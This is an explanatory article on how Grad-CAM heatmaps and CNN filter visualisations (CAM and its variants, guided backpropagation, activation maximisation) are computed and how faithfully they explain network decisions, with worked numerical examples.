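# Grad-CAM heatmaps and CNN filter visualisation as explanations of network decisions

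## What are the two kinds of picture, and what does each try to explain?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model, used mostly on images, that turns a grid of pixels into an output such as the name of an object. It learns from labelled examples, so there are no written rules for telling a cat from a dog that researchers could look up. Researchers have been making pictures to help with this since about 2009, and two kinds have become standard. Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) lays a heatmap over one image to mark the regions that support one output. Filter visualisation produces a picture of what a single part of the network responds to, whatever image the network is processing. People offer both as explanations of a network's decisions, but the two explain rather different things, and critics have argued since 2018 that neither explains enough.

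### From pixels to a class score

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described a network now called VGG-16, which is a good example because it is old and simple. It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each class in the ImageNet challenge. The challenge's 1.3 million labelled training photographs cover subjects such as dog breeds, birds and household objects.

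The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters. A filter is a small set of learned weights. Here, each filter has 27, one for each of the three colour values at each pixel in a 3-by-3 window. The network slides this window across the photograph one pixel at a time. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it, then adds up the results and a constant. The sum is high where the pixels match the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge. A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting number at each position is an activation, and the grid of activations from one filter is its feature map, also called a channel.

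The second layer applies filters to the 64 feature maps, as the first did to the photograph, so its filters respond to combinations of the first layer's patterns. VGG-16 has 13 of these convolutional layers, with 4,224 filters in total. At five points, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, halving the height and width of the maps. The last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps of only 14 by 14 cells, and moving one cell along a map corresponds to moving 16 pixels across the photograph. What filters respond to also changes with depth. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a similar but shallower network and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in the fifth.

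In VGG-16, three fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into 1,000 class scores. Every unit in these layers takes input from every unit in the layer below. A class score, or logit, is a raw number with no fixed range. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Both kinds of picture usually work from the score. One reason to prefer it is that each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell.

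Some CNNs have a much simpler ending. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed it in *Network In Network* (2013) under the name global average pooling: take the average of each feature map in the last convolutional layer and discard where in the image the activations were. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, then put a single layer of weights on top of these averages. The score for class $c$ becomes

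$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k ,$$

where $F_k$ is the average of feature map $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the learned weight that connects this map to the class. If the average of one map is 2 and its weight for "hen" is 1.5, the map adds 3 to the score for "hen".

The gradient is the change in a score per small change in an activation. If raising one activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the score for "hen" from 9.00 to 9.03, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 0.03 divided by 0.01, or 3. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activations. With global average pooling and one layer of weights, the gradient for a given filter in the last convolutional layer is the weight $w_k^c$ divided by the number of cells in the map, so it is the same for every image. In VGG-16 it varies from image to image because the fully connected layers contain ReLU steps,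 which set different units to zero for different images.

### Explaining one prediction, describing one unit

Grad-CAM tries to show where in a particular image the evidence for a particular output lies. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, illustrated it with a photograph of a dog and a cat. Using the same network, the heatmap marked the cat when they chose the class "tiger cat" and the dog when they chose "boxer". The method uses gradients to weight each feature map in a late layer, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. The heatmap therefore depends on both the photograph and the chosen class.

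Filter visualisation tries to show what a unit inside the network responds to in general. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues describe it as generating examples of what a network, or a part of one, is "looking for". The most common technique, activation maximisation, begins with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the chosen unit responds strongly. The unit may be a single position in a feature map, a whole feature map or a class score. Even when it is a class score, the resulting image does not correspond to any particular photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues set such methods aside for this reason, writing that synthesised images "visualize a model overall and not predictions for specific input images."

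An experiment by Zeiler and Fergus shows why the difference matters. They moved a grey square across each of three photographs. For every position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. In a picture of a Pomeranian, both measures depended on the dog's face. The strongest map responded to it, and the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid it. In a picture of a car, the strongest map responded to some lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. An accurate picture of the lettering filter would therefore have been a poor guide to the network's classification of the car. In the third photograph, the strongest map responded to faces, but the output depended on a dog. Three photographs are too few to tell how often this happens,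 but they show that a unit can be highly active in an image even when the classification depends mostly on something else.

The terminology is not fully settled. "Attribution" is the broad term for methods that, like Grad-CAM, assign parts of an output to parts of the input or to internal features, but *Feature Visualization* notes that some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Others distinguish between local explanations (of one prediction) and global ones (of the model as a whole). Local explanations dominate in applied work. Among the 61 studies in a September 2026 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 49 offered only local explanations and two offered only global ones.

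The two kinds of picture developed close together. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009. In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues published *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which presented both a technique for generating an artificial image representative of a class and a technique for marking the areas of a given image that count as evidence for the class. Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping in 2015. It works only for networks that end in global average pooling, a restriction that Grad-CAM removed a year later. In March 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticised the separate study of feature visualisation and attribution, and proposed interfaces that combine them.

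### Semantic, quantitative and faithful explanations

A group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published two papers in 2018, *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) and *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (Chen, Chen and colleagues). Both open with nearly the same figure, which shows an input image, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a CNN visualisation and, for contrast, the output of the group's own method. Both papers classed the heatmap and the visualisation as "pixel-level" analysis and called for explanations that are semantic and quantitative.

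Chen and colleagues applied the term "pixel-level" to two kinds of method. The first visualises network features by drawing, in pixels, the pattern a filter prefers. The second relates the pixels of an input to the output, and they counted Grad-CAM among these methods. The label fits Grad-CAM only loosely, because its map for VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues contrasted this coarse map with "pixel-space" gradient methods that show fine detail. The complaint about pixel-level explanations has little to do with resolution, since even with sharper images the viewer would still have to put into words what a heatmap's highlighted places or a filter's preferred pattern represent.

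An explanation is semantic if it uses concepts that a person can name, such as the parts of an object. It is quantitative if it measures how much each named feature raised or lowered the class score. Zhang and colleagues gave an example from bird classification that combines named parts with percentages: "a head filter contributes 2.32%, and a feet filter contributes 0.72%." Both figures are larger than an equal split would give in a layer with 512 filters, like the last one in VGG-16, where each filter would contribute about 0.2%.

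An explanation can have either property without the other. "The network relied on the head and the feet" is semantic but gives no amounts, while "Filter 217 contributed 2.32%" gives an amount but means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what filter 217 responds to. Zhang and colleagues wanted both for each individual image, because the reasons may differ between images of the same class. They suggested that a CNN may classify a standing bird mainly through filters for the head, and a flying one through filters for the wings. A person given a surgery plan by a computer will usually want reasons as well, and they thought a numerical account of those reasons would help that person decide whether to trust the plan.

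Chen and colleagues called Grad-CAM qualitative, although every cell of its heatmap holds a number. The numbers rank places in the image by importance, but they don't measure what share of the score came from the bird's head.

Faithfulness is a separate requirement, and in a sense the more basic one. Selvaraju and colleagues defined it as the ability of a visualisation to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes a faithful explanation as one that highlights features or concepts that change the output considerably when altered. A heatmap's visual appeal is not evidence that it is faithful. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap marks the water, even though most viewers would be happier with one that neatly outlined the hull.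 *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes faithfulness from localisation, the degree to which a heatmap matches the boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object.

A semantic and quantitative explanation, such as "the head contributed 2.32%", can also be unfaithful, because it makes a claim about a computation that may be false. But a completely faithful explanation would be useless to a reader. Selvaraju and colleagues pointed out that it would arguably be the entire description of the model, which for VGG-16 means 138 million learned numbers. Any explanation that a person can understand leaves something out, so it should be judged by whether the part that remains is true of the network.

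### CNNs in 2026

CNNs are no longer the leading design in computer vision. Transformers, which came from language processing, have increasingly replaced them for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters, according to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026). CNNs are still used where data are scarce, which Göller and colleagues attribute to their simplicity and efficient use of parameters on smaller datasets. They add that modern CNNs such as ConvNeXt compete with the best transformers.

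CNNs are still widely used, most clearly in medicine. Of the 127 studies of oral-cancer photographs in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, published in August 2026, 115 used CNNs, 25 used transformers, and 17 of these combined the two. CNNs are also used in clinics, for example in Transpara, a program that helps radiologists find breast cancer on mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara's maker says the version in that study uses the same algorithm as the one in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. Grad-CAM is still used alongside these networks, and appears in 9 of the 19 studies from 2026 in *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*.

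There is also a conceptual reason to study these pictures on CNNs first. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, so it has no single object that corresponds to a feature map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that nevertheless apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, and they describe six points inside a transformer block where the "feature maps" could be taken. Each choice gives the heatmap a different mathematical meaning, and most of the papers did not fully explain how they had adapted the method.

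## How does Grad-CAM compute its heatmap?

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single layer of weights. CAM is easier to understand, and the numbers in its map add up to the class score, a property that Grad-CAM mostly loses.

### Class activation mapping

In such a network, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. An average is itself a sum over cells, divided by the number of cells $Z$. The order of addition makes no difference, so we can add across the maps at each cell first and across the cells afterwards:

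$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} .$$

$A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The inner sum on the right gives one number per cell, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. A cell's value is high when the filters that respond there have large positive weights for the class. Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a sum without the $1/Z$ and set the constant term of the last layer to zero. Their cells therefore add up to the class score, and each cell's value is that position's contribution to that score.

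The weights differ between classes, so each class has its own map of the same photograph. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" had high values on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" had high values on the flat lower part.

To use CAM on a VGG network, which lacks the pooled ending, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, a pooling step and a layer of weights. They then trained the result further on the ImageNet photographs. Changes like these usually lowered accuracy by 1–2%. The loss was larger for AlexNet, an older CNN, whose error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it back down to 44.9%. The resulting map also explains the rebuilt network, so it doesn't show why the original network classified a photograph as it did.

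### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted channel weights for networks as they stand. In a pooled network, each gradient is just a learned weight divided by $Z$, so the gradients already contain what CAM needs. Other networks have no such weights, but they do have gradients. For VGG-16 the procedure of Selvaraju and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the 512 feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each with 14 by 14 cells.
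2. Choose an output, usually the score for one class before softmax.
3. Run a backward pass from that score to the feature maps. This gives one gradient for every activation, 100,352 in all.
4. Average the 196 gradients that belong to each map. The result is the map's channel weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
5. Multiply every map by its channel weight and add the 512 maps together, cell by cell.
6. Apply ReLU to each cell of the sum.
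7. Rescale the values for display, enlarge the grid from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 and lay it over the photograph.

In symbols, steps 3 to 6 are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big) .$$

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the layers after the feature maps. The method replaces those layers with one fixed multiplier per map.

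The class in step 2 need not be the one the network predicted. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. They presented this as a sign of robustness, which is fair, but it also means that a bright, well-placed heatmap doesn't show that the class scored highly. If step 7 stretches every map to the same range, a class with a near-zero probability gets a map as bright as the one for the predicted class.

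### A worked example

Take a network small enough to calculate by hand. Its last convolutional layer produces two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells,

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and feeds them to global average pooling and one layer of weights, which are 2 for the first map and −1 for the second. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

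Raising any cell of $A^1$ by a small amount raises the map's average by a quarter of that amount, and the score by half of it. All four gradients are therefore 0.5, and so is their average, the channel weight. The same arithmetic gives −0.25 for $A^2$. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its cells add up to 1.5, the class score. ReLU then removes the −0.5, and the finished heatmap has a single cell of 2.

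CAM would have used the weights 2 and −1 directly, giving 8 and −2 instead of 2 and −0.5. Each value is four times as large because each map has four cells. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that in any network with a pooled classifier, the channel weight equals the learned weight divided by $Z$, the number of cells. In the main text of their paper they state that the two weights are equal, but in the appendix they include the factor and note that rescaling for display removes it. Apart from this factor, Grad-CAM in such networks is CAM followed by a ReLU.

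The ReLU matters to anyone reading amounts off the heatmap because it removes the evidence against the class. In the example, the remaining cells add up to 2, which is more than the score. The heatmap therefore doesn't add up to the score, even in the one kind of network where the weighted sum does.

### Why the cells stop adding up to the score

A gradient is the slope at the current activations. Multiplying an activation by this slope gives its contribution to the class score only if the slope is constant from zero up to the activation's current value, as it is in a pooled network. In VGG-16, the ReLU steps in the fully connected layers generally make the slope vary, so the product doesn't match the contribution even before Grad-CAM applies its own ReLU.

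Suppose the score instead rises with the average of $A^1$ until the average reaches 0.5, then stays flat. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as $S = F_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 - 0.5)$, where $F_1$ is the average. The example's $A^1$ has an average of 1, so the score is 0.5 and its slope is zero. The channel weight is then zero and the heatmap is blank, even though the entire score comes from $A^1$. Less extreme versions of this can occur wherever a unit's response levels off, which is called saturation.

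The match fails in VGG-16 for two other reasons. First, its layers add constants, which contribute to the score but don't appear in any gradient. Second, a fully connected layer can weight the top-left cell of a map quite differently from the bottom-right cell, and the averaging in step 4 blurs that difference. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) therefore proposes multiplying gradients and activations cell by cell.

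### How the designers settled the details

Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the image. To test its effect, they put a box around the largest bright region of each heatmap and counted an error when the predicted class was wrong or the box didn't match the one people had drawn. The error rate on ImageNet was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. A separate change, letting only positive gradients pass back through the network's ReLU steps, raised the rate to 83.95%. Changing how the gradients were combined had much less effect. Taking the largest gradient in each map instead of the average gave 59.96%, and taking absolute values of the gradients gave 58.19%, slightly better than the standard method. They kept the signs anyway, because the maps looked a bit worse without them and because most ImageNet photographs contain only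 one class, so the test barely measures how well a method tells classes apart.

These tests measure localisation, so a heatmap that marked the water around a boat would have counted as an error even if the network had used the water to make its decision. The results are a good reason to use ReLU for finding objects, but much weaker evidence that it makes the heatmap more faithful to the network.

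The formula works for any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because they expected it to offer the best compromise between detecting things like object parts and recording where they are. The fully connected layers after it don't keep this location information. They found that in AlexNet and VGG-16, the heatmaps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse at shallower layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, a CNN with shortcut connections that let information skip layers, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar heatmaps, with larger changes where the feature maps shrink.

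The last convolutional layer is also the coarsest. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps to help train a network that outlines objects, the network failed on some bicycles, and they suspected that a 14 by 14 grid can't capture anything so thin. The software enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cells by blending the cells' values. This produces the smooth contours in published heatmaps but adds no information. Each cell also depends on more than the pixels beneath it. In VGG-16, the 3-by-3 windows and pooling steps mean that a cell in the last convolutional layer can draw on a region of 196 by 196 pixels, which is most of the photograph. The heatmap places each cell over one small square, which is a reasonable guess about where in that region the evidence was.

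To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged heatmap by the output of guided backpropagation, an earlier method that carries gradients back to the pixels and drops the negative ones. Guided backpropagation produces sharp edges but gives almost the same picture for "boxer" as for "tiger cat". For "tiger cat", the product, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog.

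### Evidence against a class, captions and answers

Reversing the sign of every gradient makes the heatmap mark regions that lower the score. Selvaraju and colleagues called this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident in the class. In the worked example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the weighted sum becomes −2 and 0.5, and ReLU leaves only the bottom-right cell, which is missing from the ordinary heatmap. Setting $A^2$ to all zeros would indeed raise the score, from 1.5 to 2. The ordinary and reversed heatmaps show the positive and negative parts of the same weighted sum, so a person who sees only the ordinary one misses the negative part.

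The output in step 2 can be any number whose gradients the network can compute. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a captioning program in which VGG-16 processes the image and a language model writes the caption. They took the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap highlighted both but not a woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention.

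Visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about an image, needs even less adaptation. The systems tested chose from about 1,000 possible answers, so each answer had a score, just like a class. When one system was asked the colour of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap, Grad-CAM highlighted the lower red part for the answer "red", the cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". Across 1,374 pairs of questions and images, however, Grad-CAM maps agreed only weakly with records of where people looked to answer the question. The rank correlation was 0.136, where random maps would score zero. This doesn't necessarily mean the heatmaps are wrong, since the network may have relied on other parts of the image than people did.

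### Changing the formula

Many later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change one part of it. In their August 2026 review of 57 papers on such heatmaps, Eshghi and colleagues note that most methods differ in how they estimate the channel weights, where they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover many cells. In the paper's illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells each have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, with a gradient of 1 at every active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns almost vanish from the heatmap, as a second dog in the background might. Grad-CAM++ instead takes a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with coefficients computed from second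 and third derivatives. Suitable coefficients make all three patterns in the illustration equally bright.

It is doubtful that those coefficients have much effect, as *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues. It also reports that some software labelled Grad-CAM drops negative gradients. In the worked example, where $A^2$ has only negative gradients, dropping them would change its weight from −0.25 to zero. "Grad-CAM" heatmaps in two papers may therefore have been computed differently.

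*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes the channel weights without gradients. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to lie between 0 and 1 and uses it as a mask, so that only the parts where the filter responded stay visible. The network then classifies the masked photograph, and the gain in the class score over a blank input determines the channel weight. Wang and colleagues were worried about gradient saturation and about misleading gradient weights. In one example, the map covering an animal's head had the largest gradient weight of three but raised the score least when used as a mask. Score-CAM needs a separate run of the network for every map, which means 512 runs for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, while Grad-CAM needs one forward and one partial backward pass. It also turns the gains into weights with a softmax, so even a map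 that counts against the class gets a small positive weight.

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), weights each feature map by the effect of removing it inside the network. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) defines the weight as the fall in the score when the map is set to zero, divided by the original score. In the worked example, removing $A^1$ takes the score from 1.5 to −0.5, and removing $A^2$ takes it to 2, so the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Their ratio is 4 to −1, compared with 2 to −1 in Grad-CAM, because the fall in the score already reflects how active each map was. Multiplying the weight by the map then counts the activation a second time.

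LayerCAM gives each activation its own weight instead of using one weight per feature map. The weight is the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise. Without the averaging, the method also gives usable heatmaps in shallower layers. In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues merge heatmaps from several layers to combine the fine detail of the early ones with the object-level evidence of the late ones.

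Finer-CAM leaves the rest of the formula alone and changes the score. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, point out that a heatmap for one bird species often marks features that would support a similar species just as well. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue, and differ mainly in the colour of their wings, but Grad-CAM concentrates on the body. They therefore take the gradient of $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is the similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison, 0.6 by default. The channel weights become

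$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d ,$$

and setting $\gamma$ to zero gives Grad-CAM back. With $\gamma = 1$, a feature map that supports both classes equally drops out altogether. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another would not have the same effect, because ReLU has already discarded the negative cells of each. Finer-CAM answers a different question from Grad-CAM, "why this class and not that one?", which is often what a person looking at two similar birds wants to know.

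A further group of variants chooses the weights so as to divide the score fairly among the maps.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image, and often an additional class token that it uses to classify the image. The most direct way to apply Grad-CAM is to arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each position in the list as a channel. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels again gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and the formula applies unchanged.

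Eshghi and colleagues warn that the substitution makes a substantive difference. Convolution ties each activation to a neighbourhood in the image, but a transformer's tokens exchange information through attention, which lets every token draw on all the others. By the last layer, a token in the top-left corner may contain a good deal of information about the bottom right.

Some of the methods in their review therefore drop the formula and keep only the aim of producing a class-specific map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf pass relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer, through the attention steps and shortcut connections to the patches. MCTformer adds a separate class token for each class and builds the map from the attention between that token and the patches. Displaying an ordinary transformer's attention weights would be simpler, but a token can receive a lot of attention and still have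 little effect on the final class.

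## How is a filter turned into a picture?

Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, but the weight doesn't show what the map's filter responds to. Researchers can picture this in several ways, from displaying the filter's own weights to sampling from a model of natural images. Beyond the first layer, each method relies either on real photographs or on an assumption about what photographs look like, and this choice affects the picture.

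### Weights and example photographs

A first-layer filter multiplies colour values directly, so software can display its weights as a picture, with each group of three weights as one coloured pixel. In VGG-16 this picture is 3 by 3 pixels and shows very little, but AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 by 11. Zeiler and Fergus found very fine and very coarse patterns in AlexNet's filters, with few in between. They also traced artefacts in their pictures of the second layer to AlexNet moving its first-layer filters four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the step to two pixels, and the new network classified ImageNet photographs more accurately.

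Weights in deeper layers are much harder to read. A filter in VGG-16's second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Printing them would give 64 tiny grids, one for each first-layer feature map, and a reader can't interpret the grids without knowing what those maps represent.

The usual alternative is to find real photographs that excite the filter. The software runs a large collection through the network, finds the highest activations in the filter's feature map and cuts out the part of the photograph that each one depends on. Zeiler and Fergus showed the nine strongest for each map. This method needs no assumption about natural images, but it can only show what the collection contains. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) add that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The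 top nine may also represent only one of several things that excite the filter.

Zeiler and Fergus found that image patches alone don't always show what a feature map responds to. The nine patches that most strongly activated one map in the fifth layer appeared to have little in common. Zeiler and Fergus then traced the activations back to the pixels and saw that the map was responding to grass in the background.

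### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

One method for turning a filter into a picture, deconvolution, runs the network's operations in reverse. A photograph first goes through the network as usual. The program then keeps one activation in the chosen filter's map, sets all the others in that layer to zero and works back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

Each pooling step keeps only the largest value in a block, so the program records where each maximum was on the way up and returns the value to that position on the way down. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches". The program then applies a ReLU to the signal travelling down, because the activations it is trying to reconstruct can't be negative. Finally, it applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the window it came from. The result looks like a small piece of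 the photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

Ordinary backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the activation with respect to each pixel, is almost the same procedure. The main difference is in the ReLU steps. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the value that entered the ReLU on the way up was negative, because such a unit had no effect on anything above it. Deconvolution ignores that value and blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and named the result guided backpropagation. Four units are enough to show all the cases:

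| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value entering the ReLU on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving on the way down | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Deconvolution passes on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 was active, and raising it would have lowered the chosen activation. Guided backpropagation drops this negative evidence, which makes the picture cleaner. But the values that reach the pixels are no longer true gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues note for both deconvolution and their own method. The sizes of these values therefore do not measure how much each pixel affects the activation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) treats all three methods as one family, differing mainly in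 how they pass values back through ReLU and convolutional layers.

Springenberg and colleagues were able to test how much of the picture comes from the filter and how much from the photograph. Their network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches, so they could run deconvolution without a photograph. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. Their explanation is that a higher filter responds to many variants of a pattern, so no single image excites it most, and a photograph is needed to select one variant.

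Guided backpropagation worked in the higher layers because the record of which units were active gave it information about the particular image. To give deconvolution a fairer chance, "Striving for Simplicity" added pooling to the trained network so that it had switches, then repeated the comparison on a different network that had been trained with pooling. Guided backpropagation still gave the cleaner pictures, judged by eye. Both methods start from a real photograph, so they can do without a theory of natural images, but a sharp outline in the result may owe a good deal to that photograph.

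### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation needs no photograph. It treats the pixels themselves as the unknowns and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a(x) - R(x) \big),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for the image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty that should be large for images that don't look natural. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

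$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t} .$$

The two $\epsilon$ values set the step sizes. The process is much like training a network, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

Apart from the constant and the ReLU, a first-layer filter's activation is $w \cdot x$, the sum of the colour values, each multiplied by its weight. The gradient is $w$ for every image, so each step adds a small multiple of the weights to the patch. Without a penalty, this would continue forever. With the penalty $\lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$, the ascent ends where $w - 2\lambda x = 0$, at $x = w / 2\lambda$, so the picture shows the filter's weights at a different contrast. Deeper filters have no such formula because their gradient changes with the image, and the ascent can end at any of several local maxima.

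Papers differ on what to maximise when the unit is a class. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the class score rather than the probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. They recommend maximising the softmax value, or its logarithm, if the picture should show what is particular to one unit. Finer-CAM subtracts a similar class for the same purpose in heatmaps.

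### Why the first results look like noise

Without a penalty, the resulting image is usually unrecognisable to a person. Nguyen and colleagues show one that looks like coloured static, but it strongly excites the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and CaffeNet classifies it as a bell pepper.

The number of pixels explains much of this. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the gradient for each value has a size of 0.001. Changing every value by one level in the direction that raises the activation would then increase it by about 150, if the gradients stayed constant. The objective does not require neighbouring pixels to change together, and Zhu and Cangelosi note that these gradients often have large high-frequency components, meaning patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. The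 training images contained no such static, so training did little to determine how the network should respond to it.

Starting from a photograph instead of noise can produce an adversarial example, such as a very slightly altered picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". So the static does excite the unit, often very strongly, and isn't a failure of the optimisation. A penalty that removes the static makes the picture readable by hiding part of what the unit responds to.

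### What each remedy assumes

Simonyan and colleagues used the L2 penalty from the example above, which adds up the squares of all the pixel values. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (Zhou and Kainz, 2018) reports that plain gradient ascent could produce some recognisable features for hidden units but failed for class scores, and that adding the penalty made the class images easier to interpret. The software normally subtracts an average image first, so the penalty pulls pixels towards the average, on the assumption that natural pixels stay close to it. This tones down extreme colours. But the penalty treats each pixel separately, so a fine checkerboard of light and dark gets the same penalty as an image with one light half and one dark half.

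Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, penalise large pixel values more steeply, with a sixth power, and forbid any above a fixed limit. They explain that in a network without normalisation layers, such as VGG-16, activations grow with the range of pixel values. Without a limit, the program could raise the score just by increasing the contrast.

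A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the checkerboard receives a large penalty. The assumption is that natural images consist of smooth patches. An exponent $\beta$, applied to each difference, determines how sharp edges are penalised relative to gradual ones. Suppose the brightness has to rise by 8 along a row of pixels. With $\beta = 1$, a single jump of 8 and four steps of 2 both add 8 to the penalty. With $\beta = 2$, the jump adds 64 and the four steps add 16 in total, so minimising the penalty favours a gentle slope. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that $\beta = 1$ left isolated spikes in their images and chose $\beta = 2$, accepting some blur. A soft edge in one of their pictures is therefore poor evidence that the unit responds more strongly to soft edges than to sharp ones.

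Yosinski and colleagues used a more direct method, blurring the image slightly at every step. This is based on much the same assumption as total variation. Changing the image directly is also more flexible, because the program can apply any operation, including ones that have no gradient.
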